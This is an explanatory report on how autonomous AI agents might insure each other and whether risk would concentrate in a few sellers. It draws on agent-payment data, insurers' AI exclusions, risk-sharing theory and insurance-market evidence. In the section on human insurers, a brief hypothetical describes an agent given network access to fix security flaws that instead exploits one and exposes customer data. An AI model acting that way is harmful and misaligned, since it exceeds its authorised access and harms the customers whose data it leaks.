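# Risk concentration when autonomous AI agents trade and insure each other

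## How AI agents might trade and insure each other's risks

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts for a person or firm with little supervision. Some agents can also make payments and contracts. Doing business exposes their owners to losses. A supplier may fail to deliver, a customer may not pay, or the agent itself may order the wrong part. The usual protection is insurance, in which one party pays another to take over a possible loss. Agents could buy insurance from human companies or from each other.

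Suppose ten thousand agents act for different owners. One books freight, another rents out computing power, and a third manages a small fund's cash. Any agent can offer another a contract such as "pay me $12 now, and I will pay you $100 if your shipment goes missing". Some agents charge less than others for the same contract, so buyers choose them. A few sellers might end up selling most of the contracts, which could endanger the many agents that rely on them.

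### How a risk gets a price

Risk aversion means preferring a certain sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. Someone who would rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100 or nothing is risk averse. Economists describe the strength of this preference with a utility function, which assigns a number to each level of wealth w. A common choice is the constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) function, u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw). The coefficient α sets how quickly extra money loses its value to the agent. Its inverse, 1/α, is the agent's risk tolerance, measured in dollars. A freight agent with α = 0.01 has a risk tolerance of $100, while a fund's agent with α = 0.001 has a risk tolerance of $1,000.

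Now give the freight agent a 10% chance of losing $100, so that the loss costs $10 on average. To find the most it would pay to be rid of the risk, set the utility of paying a sure amount P equal to the expected utility of keeping the risk. With p for the probability and L for the loss, this gives

P = (1/α) ln(1 − p + p·e^(αL)).

For the freight agent, P is $15.86. The same formula gives $10.46 as the least the fund's agent would accept to take on the loss. Any price between the two leaves both agents better off. If they settle on $12, that is the premium, and the contract is insurance. Wealth cancels from both sides and does not appear in the formula, so a CARA agent quotes the same price whether it is rich or poor. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it is a bad description of any seller that could go broke.

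Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance. If the fund's agent has covered 500 such shipments, it expects about $5,000 of losses and may pay another agent to cover losses beyond the first $6,000. A credit default swap (CDS) gives similar protection against default on a debt. An agent whose owner holds a firm's $1,000 bond pays a seller $20 a year, and the seller covers the loss if the firm defaults.

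All of these contracts depend on the seller's ability to pay. If the shipment disappears when the seller has $40 left, the buyer gets $40 instead of $100. The chance of such a shortfall is called counterparty risk. Collateral reduces this risk because the seller locks up $100 at the start, and the buyer can collect from that. Limited liability means that an owner can lose no more than the capital they put in, so the buyer bears the rest of the loss. If the owner set up the selling agent as a company with $40 of capital, the owner loses the $40 and the buyer loses the other $60. A seller that has insured 3,000 agents is a hub, a participant whose payments many others depend on, and a shortfall there can affect all of its customers at once.

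### Why agents might trade at scale

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes developers' efforts to build agents that can take a very general instruction, such as turning $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, and work out the rest. Such an agent would have to buy, sell and make contracts. Hadfield and Koh also expect agents to lower transaction costs, since they can search a market and compare prices on their own. Risks too small to justify a human broker's time could then be worth trading, though this is an inference, as the chapter does not discuss agents insuring each other.

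The same chapter gives a reason to doubt that trade between owners will grow without limit. If AI makes it cheap to coordinate work, firms may expand and bring that work in-house. Hadfield and Koh discuss a model in which a few large firms replace many specialised ones. That would leave fewer separate owners to swap risks with each other.

Agents also lack the legal status that human traders have. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to provide it. A registry could tie each agent to a person or firm that is legally responsible for everything it does, though few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent. Or the law could treat agents like corporations, which can sue and be sued and have their own assets that a court can seize. An insurer agent with this corporate status could owe far more than it holds, and its customers could claim only the assets it has.

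In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, are more confident that agents will trade widely. They think current trends lead by default to a vast agent economy that nobody designed. In one of their examples, a robot pays a second robot to do a task nearby, and the second pays an online agent for information on whether the price is fair. In another, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation, and the one that gives way receives compensation. Agents that pay each other for time, energy and concessions could easily pay each other to carry risk too, although these examples do not include such payments.

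Their main worry is what they call permeability, or how much events in agent markets affect the human economy and vice versa. They cite the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading algorithms helped set off a sudden market collapse, as a warning of what could spill over. Insurance would be a permeable part of any agent economy because the losses and the premiums belong to human owners.

### What agents pay for in 2026

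Agents already make payments, though far fewer than the headline figures suggest. The most widely used system is x402, which the crypto company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. A program requests something from a server, the server replies with a price, and the program signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to the dollar. The developer funds the agent's wallet in advance and does not approve each purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with proving that a purchase reflects what the owner wanted, and *Paying to Know* (2026) treats the two systems as complements.

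*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted a total of roughly 1,500 x402 payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, by mid-2025 and more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% were for less than 10 cents.

Most of these payments are probably not trade between independent parties. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made on Base over 280 days. About 21% were fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 64% moved between linked wallets, possibly to inflate volume deliberately or as part of a platform's own bookkeeping. The researchers could trace only $187,861 to services they could name, and they estimate that payments between independent parties totaled at most $20.3 million.

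A second estimate starts from the payer. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) began with $52.7 million of x402 payments on three blockchains and removed self-payments and other suspicious flows. Of the remaining $25.6 million, between 0.6% and 7.5% appeared to come from agents rather than ordinary scripts, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. Hodge says the test may undercount agents because it treats a payer that repeats one fixed price as a script, and many real agents may do that.

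Ling and colleagues also found extreme concentration. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one party has everything, was above 0.98 for payers, recipients and value, and payments formed star shapes around central operators. These stars are largely operators moving money among linked wallets, and a wallet that receives many payments for data owes its customers nothing if a disaster strikes, so the concentration is not early evidence of risk hubs.

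### How human insurers treat AI agents

Firms that use agents can still buy insurance from human companies, but the terms are changing quickly. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that many insurers are removing AI from standard business policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could void the cover. In July the body that writes standard policy language for American insurers confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

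Insurers do not always use the exclusions they file. AIG, for example, obtained the option but says it has no current plans to use it. However, Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that there are 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions already in force, and that "admitted" insurers, those licensed by state regulators, offer no replacement.

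Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers are instead mainly clarifying how existing policy wording applies to AI, though some executives are discussing targeted exclusions. The wording matters because an agent can cause a loss that fits no familiar category. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its network to repair security flaws, and the agent exploits one of them and exposes customer data. No outside hacker was involved, and the agent's access was authorised at first.

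CSIS describes a similar difficulty with the word "user". If a policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, it may not cover what a rogue agent does. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over coverage as the new exclusions spread. The head of the insurance broker Marsh also warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

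A few specialists sell cover for AI failures directly. Munich Re's aiSure pays when a model's measured performance falls below an agreed level. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million in cover per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, expects several such products to work in layers alongside existing policies. For all of these products, a human institution sets the price, holds the capital and pays the claim.

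### The Insured Agents proposal

The most direct proposal for agents to insure other agents is *Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2026), which dates from December 2025. It addresses a trust problem. Anyone can cheaply create an agent, let it misbehave, and replace it with another under a new name. One remedy is to make every agent post a deposit that it forfeits for misconduct, but this ties up a lot of capital, and someone has to judge misconduct across thousands of different tasks. Hu and Chen propose that specialised insurer agents put up the money and judge misconduct. Their scheme has four roles: a service agent that does the work, a user who hires it, an insurer, and a verifier that settles disputes. An agent or a human institution can fill any role.

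1. The insurer examines the service agent and sells it a policy. The insurer then posts a stake, money locked in a shared registry under the service agent's identity. The service agent pays a premium and may post a smaller deductible.
2. The service agent shows proof of cover to the user, who can insist on a minimum amount or on particular insurers.
3. While the work goes on, the insurer checks it. The service agent gives the insurer private access to its logs, which it would not want to publish.
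4. If something goes wrong, the user files a claim with evidence and a small bond. The insurer pays or refuses.
5. If the insurer refuses, the user can post a further bond, which the insurer must match, and the verifier decides. A valid claim comes out of the insurer's stake, and possibly out of the deductible as well. A user who loses forfeits the bond and pays the verifier's fee.

Hu and Chen prove that honest behaviour is an equilibrium of this game under three conditions. First, the service agent's deductible plus the value of its future business must exceed what it could gain by cheating. For example, an agent with a $10 deductible and $40 of future business would not cheat to gain $30. Second, the user must find it worthwhile to pursue a valid claim, which Hu and Chen write as 2L + B > F, where L is the loss, B the bond and F the verifier's fee. They use 2L because they count winning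 as a gain of L and dropping the claim as a loss of L. If compensation only makes the user whole, the condition should be the stricter L + B > F. Third, the insurer's stake must be at least as large as the loss.

The stake condition assumes that the insurer can pay, and it applies to only one transaction at a time. An insurer with a $1,000 stake behind a hundred policies of $100 each satisfies it for every policy taken alone, yet can pay only ten claims at once. Hu and Chen expect correlated losses, which tend to occur together, when many agents run on the same underlying model, but they leave open how insurers should handle them.

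Their model also assumes that everyone is risk neutral, caring only about average payoffs. Agents buy insurance because users demand proof of cover, not because they dislike risk, so the model cannot show whether risk would concentrate among the most risk-tolerant sellers. The proposal does include something like a hub, a "master insurer" that would post the final bond. Below it, specialist insurers would each certify one aspect of an agent, such as its resistance to manipulation or its handling of money. If a few master insurers served most agents, many users would depend on those insurers' bonds.

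Hu and Chen call the scheme a design pattern rather than a finished protocol, and *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) lists it among proposals. The Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for settling agents' transactions and compensating users, is also a proposal, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) is a blueprint for how insurers could cover agents. The payments and the human-run policies already exist, but insurance between AI agents is still at the design stage, with no known working market as of early December 2026.

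## The view that the most risk-tolerant agents should hold the most risk

The freight agent and the fund's agent in the earlier example both gained when the fund's agent insured the whole shipment, but they could have gained slightly more if the freight agent had kept one-eleventh of the loss and paid a lower premium. The best split is in proportion to their risk tolerances, and the fund's agent is ten times as tolerant. Economists have extended this rule to any number of participants, and it is the main reason to think a market can work well when a few agents hold most of the risk.

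The rule comes from 1960s economic theory about human insurers and investors. *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market* (Borch, 1962) studies insurance companies that trade parts of their portfolios with each other. *The theory of syndicates* (Wilson, 1968) studies groups whose members make a common decision under uncertainty and divide the result. The mathematics requires only that each participant acts on a utility function, so it would also apply to AI agents that do so consistently, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

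### The sharing formula

Borch and Wilson looked for Pareto optimal arrangements, in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Suppose an extra dollar of loss hurts agent A twice as much as agent B in a mild year, but five times as much in a disaster. A can offer to pay more in mild years if B pays more in disasters, and both gain. Such trades run out only when the ratio is the same in every outcome. Borch (1985), in *A Theory of Insurance Premiums*, writes this condition as

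k_i · u_i′ = the same amount for every agent i, in every outcome.

Here u_i′ is agent i's marginal utility, the value it puts on one more dollar, and k_i is a fixed weight that reflects how good a deal the agent obtained.

Now let CARA agents with tolerances t_1, t_2 and so on cover a total loss X, with agent i paying L_i. The marginal utility of a CARA agent is proportional to e^(L_i/t_i), so the condition becomes k_i · e^(L_i/t_i) = m(X), where m(X) depends on the total loss but not on the agent. Taking logarithms and multiplying by t_i gives

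L_i = t_i ln m(X) − t_i ln k_i.

The payments must add up to X. If T is the sum of all the tolerances, then T ln m(X) equals X plus a constant, and substituting this back gives

L_i = (t_i / T) · X + c_i.

Each agent pays a fixed percentage of the loss, equal to its tolerance divided by the sum of all tolerances. The constants c_i are side payments, such as premiums, and add up to zero.

This formula does not include the probabilities of different losses, so the same percentages are best whether the risk is mild or severe. *Optimal Risk Exchanges* credits Borch with the general point that utility functions alone determine the form of the agreement. The side payments remain open to negotiation.

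Borch also shows that at a Pareto optimum the market's risk tolerance equals the sum of its members' tolerances. A group of CARA agents that shares risk this way therefore accepts and refuses the same contracts as a single agent with tolerance T.

### Three insurers and a pool of clients

Suppose three insurer agents have risk tolerances of 10, 30 and 160, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. They cover a pool of clients whose total loss has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 60. The tolerances add up to 200, so the first insurer should take 5% of the loss, the second 15% and the third 80%.

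A normal distribution makes the benefit easy to calculate. If a CARA agent takes a share s of a loss with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the certain payment it would find equally bad is

sμ + s²σ² / (2t).

The term sμ is the agent's expected claims, and s²σ²/(2t) is its cost of bearing risk. If the agent doubles its share s, that cost quadruples.

| Insurer | Risk tolerance | Efficient share | Cost of bearing the efficient share | Cost of bearing an equal third |
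|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 5% | 0.45 | 20.00 |
| Middle | 30 | 15% | 1.35 | 6.67 |
| Large | 160 | 80% | 7.20 | 1.25 |
| Total | 200 | 100% | 9.00 | 27.92 |

Equal shares triple the total cost, mostly because the small insurer is so averse to the risk it has to carry, although they look safer because no insurer dominates. Giving the whole pool to the large insurer costs 11.25, which is also more than 9. The large insurer would need at least 111.25 to cover the pool alone, while the three together could do it for 109, because even very cautious insurers can lower the total cost by taking small shares.

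The normal distribution is only an approximation, since it gives about a 5% chance of a negative total loss. The example also leaves out the clients' own tolerance. If their combined tolerance were 50, they would together keep 20% of the pooled loss under the formula.

### What the insurers charge

Let P be the premium for the whole pool, and suppose that each insurer takes P as given and chooses its share. It earns s(P − μ) on average and bears a cost of s²σ²/(2t), so its best choice is s = t(P − μ)/σ². The shares must add up to one, which gives

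P = μ + σ²/T = 100 + 3,600/200 = 118.

At this premium, the insurers choose the efficient shares. The premium is 18 above the average loss, although bearing the risk costs the group only 9. This is because each insurer takes on risk until the last slice costs as much as it earns, and that slice costs twice as much as the average one. The insurers keep the other 9 as their gain from the trade.

Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, finds the same factor of two among investors. Three shareholders trade shares in a gamble that pays $5 million or nothing with equal probability. The market price is $0.70 million below the average payoff, about twice the $0.35 million that bearing the risk costs the shareholders.

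In Borch's 1962 model, companies that take prices as given do not in general reach an efficient (Pareto optimal) arrangement, and they have to negotiate. However, two later works, *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Syndicate* and Borch's *Problems in the Economic Theory of Insurance*, find that competitive equilibrium is Pareto optimal. CARA insurers need only a very simple market in which they trade percentages of the pool.

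A more practical difficulty is that an insurer with 80% of the market has little reason to accept the market price as given. Suppose the two smaller insurers respond to the premium as before and the clients buy full cover at any price. The large insurer then does best by cutting its share to 44%, which raises the premium to 150. Its gain after the cost of risk rises from 7.2 to 20, but the group's total cost of bearing risk rises from 9 to about 16. The efficiency case therefore depends on something that restrains the large insurer, such as the threat that another tolerant agent will enter the market.

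### When one agent takes everything

If the large insurer's tolerance were 1,600 instead of 160, its efficient share would be 97.6% and the competitive premium about 102. At 16,000, its share would be 99.75%. Its share reaches 100% only if it is risk neutral, meaning its tolerance is infinite, and the premium then falls to the average loss of 100. If several insurers are risk neutral, they should together hold all the risk, but the theory does not determine how they divide it.

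AI agents could come close to this limit by design. A developer who instructs an agent only to maximise expected profit has asked for a risk-neutral agent. If they followed that instruction exactly, a few such agents in a market of cautious ones would take nearly all the risk.

Many similar agents would instead spread the risk widely. Suppose 200 insurers, each with a tolerance of 1, replace the three in the example. Total tolerance is still 200, so the cost of bearing the risk is still 9 and the premium 118, but no insurer holds more than 0.5% of the loss. Concentration is efficient only when tolerances are unequal, and it does not itself reduce the cost.

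The formula is exact for CARA agents and often a good approximation for others. Smith's three shareholders have risk tolerances of $2 million, $3.33 million and $3 million, and the last two tolerances vary with wealth. The formula gives shares of 24%, 40% and 36%. For the $5 million gamble, their equilibrium shares are 22.85%, 39.72% and 37.44%.

The approximation can fail for very large losses. Borch (1985) pairs a CARA agent with one whose utility is logarithmic, u(x) = log(c + x), which falls without limit as the agent's loss approaches c. Under any Pareto optimal arrangement, this second agent never pays more than c. The CARA agent, whose utility function takes no account of ruin, pays the rest, however large the loss.

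### Why concentration can grow

A CARA agent's risk tolerance stays the same as its wealth grows, but real firms usually take bigger risks as they get richer. Smith reports two rules of thumb from consultants who help companies make risky decisions. Under the first, a firm's risk tolerance is about a sixth of the book value of its equity. Under the second, it is about 20% of the firm's market value. Smith also cites a study of oil and gas companies that found much lower tolerances and a less regular relationship between tolerance and company size.

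Smith argues that large companies with diversified shareholders should be far more tolerant of risk than these rules suggest. A shareholder who owns $10,000 of shares in a $10 billion company bears one-millionth of any loss. If that person's own risk tolerance is $100,000, they would want the company to act as if its tolerance were $100 billion. By the same logic, an insurer agent that belongs to a large public company should be almost risk neutral about ordinary contracts. It would underbid agents with a single owner and take most of their business.

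Insurers also earn premiums for the risk they bear. At a premium of 118, the large insurer collects 94.4 and expects to pay 80, for an average profit of 14.4. The middle insurer's average profit is 2.7 and the small one's is 0.9. If risk tolerance rises with capital, these profits let insurers take on more risk in the next period.

This does not automatically make the large insurer's share grow. Suppose each insurer's tolerance is 20% of its capital, so that they start with capital of 50, 150 and 800. Each then expects to earn 1.8% on its capital, so they grow at the same average rate and their shares stay the same.

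The large insurer's share grows if it has more risk tolerance relative to its capital than the others. Suppose all three insurers start with 200 of capital each, and their tolerances are 5%, 15% and 80% of their capital. After an average year, the large insurer's efficient share rises from 80% to 80.9%. After a bad year with a total loss of 160, it has to pay 128, and its efficient share falls to 77.4%. The group's total tolerance also falls, from 200 to 172, so the next premium rises to about 121. This kind of concentration builds up slowly in good years and partly reverses in bad ones.

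Repeated dealing can also change the best split of risk. *The Dynamics of Optimal Risk Sharing* (2014) considers two investors who contract with each other repeatedly. If both are fairly risk-tolerant, the less risk-averse one should take on less risk than under the one-period rule. The shares in the three-insurer example may therefore overstate how concentrated risk should be in a long-running market.

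### Evidence from villages in India and Thailand

No one has tested the theory on AI agents that insure each other, but economists have tested it on farming villages. Households there face bad harvests and illness with little formal insurance, and help each other through gifts and loans. If they share risk efficiently, a household's consumption should depend on how the whole village is doing rather than on its own income. The consumption of more risk-tolerant households should also vary more, because they absorb more of the village's losses in bad times and receive more of its gains in good times.

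Older tests of efficient risk sharing assumed that all households had the same attitude to risk. *Testing Efficient Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences* (Mazzocco and Saini, 2012) argues that this assumption can lead the tests to reject efficient risk sharing where it exists. A risk-tolerant household whose consumption swings more than the village average looks badly insured, when it is actually insuring the other households.

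Mazzocco and Saini used roughly monthly records from three Indian villages between 1975 and 1985, collected by an agricultural research institute. For each pair of households, they estimated how much each one spends at different levels of the pair's combined spending. The two spending curves cross if the more cautious household spends more than its partner when the total is low and less when it is high. This cannot happen if both have the same attitude to risk and share it efficiently. In a 2008 draft, between 16% and 35% of pairs failed the test of identical attitudes, depending on the village and method. In the published article, they found that households shared risk efficiently within castes but not across whole villages.

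Part of the case for their method later proved wrong. Shrinivas and Fafchamps (2018), in a comment under the same title, reran the analysis and found that the article had misreported the older test. The column labelled as the effect of a household's non-labour income contained the effect of village spending. The calculations for castes also used village averages instead of caste averages.

In the published table, the older test rejected efficient sharing in all 13 castes. After both corrections, that fell to five, and to one when Shrinivas and Fafchamps allowed for the number of tests. Mazzocco and Saini acknowledged the errors in an erratum. Their test still finds that attitudes to risk differ in eight of the 13 castes, but the corrections weaken the claim that ignoring those differences leads to badly wrong conclusions about risk sharing.

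The Thai evidence is broader, covering 505 households in 16 villages every month for seven years. In *Heterogeneity and risk sharing in village economies*, Chiappori, Samphantharak and colleagues (2014) estimated each household's risk tolerance from how closely its consumption moved with its neighbours', after removing long-term trends and seasonal patterns. They then checked whether a household's own income still affected its consumption.

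Income had a statistically significant effect in only one of the 16 villages. Across all the villages combined, there was weak evidence against full insurance (p = 0.045) and much stronger evidence against identical attitudes to risk, with a p-value of about one in eight million. However, the older test, which ignores differences in attitude, did not reject full insurance in these villages either.

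The method is partly circular, because its estimates of risk tolerance assume the full insurance that the researchers then test. Chiappori and colleagues calculate that if the villages share risk at least as well as American households do, each estimate reflects at least 91% true tolerance. A separate method, which uses households' investments and does not assume full insurance, gave estimates that were positively correlated with the first set in most villages.

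They also calculated who would gain from removing all village-wide risk. A household of average risk tolerance would give up around 1% of its consumption for this, though the estimate is imprecise. Very tolerant households would lose, because they would no longer earn anything for protecting others. In one village, the most cautious households would gain about 3% of their consumption, while a household with five times the average tolerance would lose about 4%. These figures come from a model, not recorded payments, but they fit the theory's prediction that people who bear more risk earn a premium for it.

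The Thai data show nothing like an 80% hub. The highest estimate of risk tolerance was 3.85 times the village average, in a sample of 31 households. If those households all consumed the same amount, the most tolerant one would bear about 12% of the group's shared risk. That figure is probably too high, since random error makes the extreme estimates more extreme.

The researchers found no link between wealth and risk tolerance measured relative to consumption. Richer participants can still take more risk in dollars, because a 10% swing is a larger amount of money for a rich household than for a poor one. The finding does count against the idea that more risk-tolerant households steadily become richer than their neighbours.

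### What the efficiency case assumes

Villagers know each other and can see whether a neighbour's crop has failed. AI agents that trade with each other may lack these advantages, and the theory depends on three conditions that villages meet more easily.

One condition is that participants agree about the probabilities. If they disagree, a seller can end up with a large share of the risk because it is optimistic. In the three-insurer example, if the middle insurer wrongly believes that the average loss is 60 instead of 100, the premium falls to 112 and that insurer's share rises from 15% to 43%. The total cost of bearing the risk rises from 9 to 14.7. If the large insurer makes the same mistake, it takes the whole pool for a premium of 82.5, which is less than the true average loss. A client who compares prices cannot tell whether a seller charges less because it tolerates more risk or because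 it underestimates the loss.

A group whose members disagree can still behave like a single decision maker. *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (Wilson, 1967) identified a case in which the group's beliefs are a blend of its members' beliefs. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrected Wilson's main 1968 result by showing that, when beliefs differ, linear contracts are sufficient for a group to behave like a single decision maker but not always necessary. The blended belief may still be wrong. In the three-insurer example, each insurer's estimate is weighted in proportion to its risk tolerance, so the large insurer's estimate gets 80% of the weight.

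The theory also assumes that everyone can see the risks. Borch (1985) assumes that reinsurers deal in utmost good faith and hide nothing. If half the clients have an expected loss of $5 and half $15, and the insurer cannot tell them apart, a premium based on the average of $10 attracts the risky clients and may drive the safe ones away. If the safe clients leave, the insurer's expected loss rises to $15 per client. Clients may also become careless once they have cover. Hu and Chen's proposal to give insurers private access to an agent's logs would reduce both problems, but only if the logs show how risky the agent is and whether it has become careless.

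Finally, the theory assumes that sellers pay what they owe. In *Reciprocal Reinsurance Treaties*, Borch wrote down what a client would receive if its reinsurer became insolvent, then ignored that possibility in the rest of the analysis. In the three-insurer example, a total loss of 220, two standard deviations above the mean, would require the large insurer to pay 176. It collected 94.4 in premiums, so the other 81.6 would have to come from its own capital. Its risk tolerance of 160 does not guarantee that it has this money, because a CARA agent with no capital would quote the same price.

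## The view that the cheapest insurer may be unable to pay

The large insurer in the three-agent pool took 80% of the risk because it had the highest risk tolerance. Suppose it has capital of 60, again in thousands of dollars, so that with the 94.4 it collects in premiums it has 154.4 to pay claims. It fails if the pool's total loss exceeds about 193, which has roughly a 6% chance. At a total loss of 220, it owes 176 and can pay about 88% of that.

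A more risk-tolerant insurer with the same capital would fail more often. If it were risk neutral, it would take the whole pool for a premium of 100 and have 160 to pay claims. It would fail about 16% of the time. At a loss of 220, its clients would get 73% of what it owed them.

Critics of concentration worry that buyers who look for the lowest price will choose insurers that cannot pay claims. Their argument rests mostly on economic theory, with some evidence from human insurance and credit markets.

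### Why a seller may charge little

A seller may really be tolerant of risk, or have so much capital that the possible loss hardly matters. It may have limited liability and ignore any loss beyond its capital. It may underestimate the risk. Or its owner may tell it to sell as many policies as possible, or reward it for doing so.

Of the reasons for a low price, only the seller's tolerance for risk and ample capital are good for the buyer, and neither explains a price below the average loss. If a policy has a 10% chance of paying $100, a seller that is certain to pay needs a premium of at least $10, or slightly less if it earns interest before claims arrive. An agent that earns a $3 bonus per policy would sell this one for $7 and lose an average of $3 of its owner's capital on each sale.

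A price below $10 is a warning sign, but it can have an innocent cause. Harrington and Danzon (1994), in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, note that insurers may charge new customers less than cost and recover the money when those customers renew. A seller that charges more than $10 may still be unsound, since a weak seller can charge as much as a strong one if buyers do not check whether it can pay.

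### How limited liability lowers the price

Suppose a seller with $20 of capital sells this policy for a premium P. If no loss occurs, its owner has 20 + P. If the loss occurs, the seller pays out everything and the owner has nothing. The owner would have had $20 without the sale, so a risk-neutral owner breaks even when

0.9 × (20 + P) = 20,

which gives P = $2.22. The buyer then receives $22.22 after a $100 loss. The same calculation works for other amounts of capital:

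| Seller's capital | Lowest premium it would accept | What the buyer receives after a $100 loss |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $20 | $2.22 | $22.22 |
| $50 | $5.56 | $55.56 |
| $90 | $10.00 | $100.00 |

At these prices, a buyer who knows the seller's capital gets a fair deal, since a 10% chance of $22.22 is worth $2.22 on average. But the seller with $20 of capital could charge $6 to a buyer who expects the full $100, and still undercut every sound competitor. That buyer would get a 10% chance of $26, worth $2.60 on average, and the remaining $3.40 of the premium would be the owner's expected profit.

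Owners behave more carefully when failure would destroy a valuable business. Harrington and Danzon call the value at risk franchise value, which includes an insurer's reputation and its future profits from renewals. If the seller with $20 also had $70 of franchise value to lose in bankruptcy, its lowest premium would rise to $10, the same as a sound seller's, but it would still have only $30 to pay the claim.

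### How the cheapest seller can be the most mistaken

Now suppose ten sellers each estimate the average loss on the policy. Their estimates are correct on average, but each has an independent error with a standard deviation of $2. If each seller offers the policy at its own estimate, the lowest offer will average about $6.90. With 100 sellers, it will average about $5. The seller that wins the business is often the one that underestimated the loss the most, which economists call the winner's curse.

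Sellers can avoid the winner's curse by adding a margin for it to their prices. If they all add the right margin, and some strong assumptions hold, the winning price approaches the true cost as the number of sellers grows. Harrington and Danzon expect inexperienced insurers to add too little. They also argue that established insurers may match a rival's low price for a while to keep customers whose renewals are profitable. A few careless sellers could therefore lower prices across a market.

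### Evidence from American liability insurers

Harrington and Danzon compared the two explanations, limited liability and low estimates, using data on American general liability insurers from 1980 to 1982. Prices were falling then, and rose sharply a few years later. They could not observe the price of identical policies, so they instead measured how fast each insurer's total premiums grew and how much it later raised its first estimate of a year's claims. Both should be high for an insurer that charges too little.

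The two measures rose together. Both were generally higher for insurers that passed more of their liabilities to reinsurers, a practice that can hide rapid growth from regulators. Mutual insurers generally had lower scores on both, and they have less reason to gamble with customers' money because their customers own them. Inexperience did not predict high scores on both measures, although the winner's curse would suggest that it should. The pattern fits weak incentives to stay solvent better than honest mistakes, although the whole industry also made large forecasting errors in those years.

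A later study of medical malpractice insurance separates the explanations less clearly. *"Crises" in Medical Malpractice Insurance* (Harrington, Danzon and Epstein, 2008) covers 1994 to 1999, when prices were again low. Among growing insurers, those with faster premium growth later had to raise their loss estimates more. Insurers that did not specialise in malpractice were probably more likely to underprice, which could reflect poor information, weak incentives or both.

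The largest malpractice insurer, St. Paul, announced in December 2001 that it would leave the market, and some others became insolvent. The researchers tested whether unusually fast growth predicted insolvency, but the result was inconclusive, possibly because so few insurers failed. The evidence that some fast-growing insurers charge too little is therefore stronger than the evidence that they fail to pay.

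### Promises that other buyers cannot see

A buyer who checks a seller's capital may still not know how many others have a claim on it. Suppose the $20 seller sells ten policies against the same event for $6 each. It then has $80, so if the event happens, each buyer gets $8 instead of the $26 a single buyer would have received. Each extra sale makes the earlier policies worth less, and their buyers cannot prevent it.

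*Counterparty risk externality* (Acharya and Bisin, 2014) shows that sellers can promise more insurance than they can pay even when buyers correctly foresee default. In its example, a bad outcome has a 10% chance of occurring. If it occurs, sellers have 10 units of wealth and owe 1 unit on each contract. A seller that defaults also bears a penalty for every contract it has sold. If the penalty is above about 0.55 per contract, nobody defaults. At 0.5, sellers sell about 11 contracts and pay 0.91 on each. At 0.01, they sell about 548 and pay 0.02 on each.

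Buyers expect these low payments, so the price per contract falls from 0.30 to less than 0.01. Sellers still issue too many contracts, because no buyer can see a seller's total sales and charge it for the damage done by each extra contract. A seller that already expects to default collects another premium and pays nothing more in claims, since its 10 units are already committed. In this example buyers are no worse off, and the waste is the cost of default, which sellers bear. Acharya and Bisin note that in real markets the damage could spread to others, and they cite AIG as an example of large hidden exposures.

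If the price depended on a seller's total sales, the incentive to oversell would disappear. Once the seller had promised all 10 units, further sales would lower the price enough to leave its total income unchanged, while its default costs kept rising. Such pricing is harder to arrange when sellers also buy protection from each other, because the right price for one seller then depends on the positions of the agents that insure it and of the agents that insure those.

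### What sellers do after the sale

An insurer that can pay claims when it sells a policy may become unable to pay later. Thompson (2010), in *Counterparty Risk in Financial Contracts*, studies how insurers invest their premiums. In an earlier version, *Counterparty Risk in Insurance Contracts* (2007), an insurer divides the premium between cash and assets that earn more but are not available when a claim arrives. The buyer pays in advance and cannot control this choice.

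An insurer that thinks a claim is unlikely will hold less cash. Suppose it can earn $8 by locking up $100 for a year, but would lose $30 if it had to sell early to pay a claim. If the chance of a claim is 10%, locking up the money has an expected gain of $7.20 and an expected loss of $3, so it is worthwhile. If the chance is 30%, the expected gain is $5.60 and the expected loss is $9, so the insurer keeps the cash. The insurer is therefore more likely to be unable to pay a claim when the buyer's risk looked safer.

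Paying a higher premium does not generally help in Thompson's model, because the insurer puts the extra money into higher-earning assets. Splitting a contract among several insurers may not help either, since each faces a smaller claim and has less reason to hold cash. This weakens the idea that buyers would be safer if many small sellers replaced a hub. More encouragingly, buyers with risky loans in the model may admit the risk and pay more, because an insurer that expects a claim holds more cash.

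Biais, Heider and Hoerova (2016), in *Risk-sharing or risk-taking?*, consider how a seller of protection manages its other assets, which stay safe only if it spends effort on them. The seller is risk neutral, so under the theory of efficient risk sharing it would bear all the risk. After it sells protection, news may arrive that makes a claim more likely.

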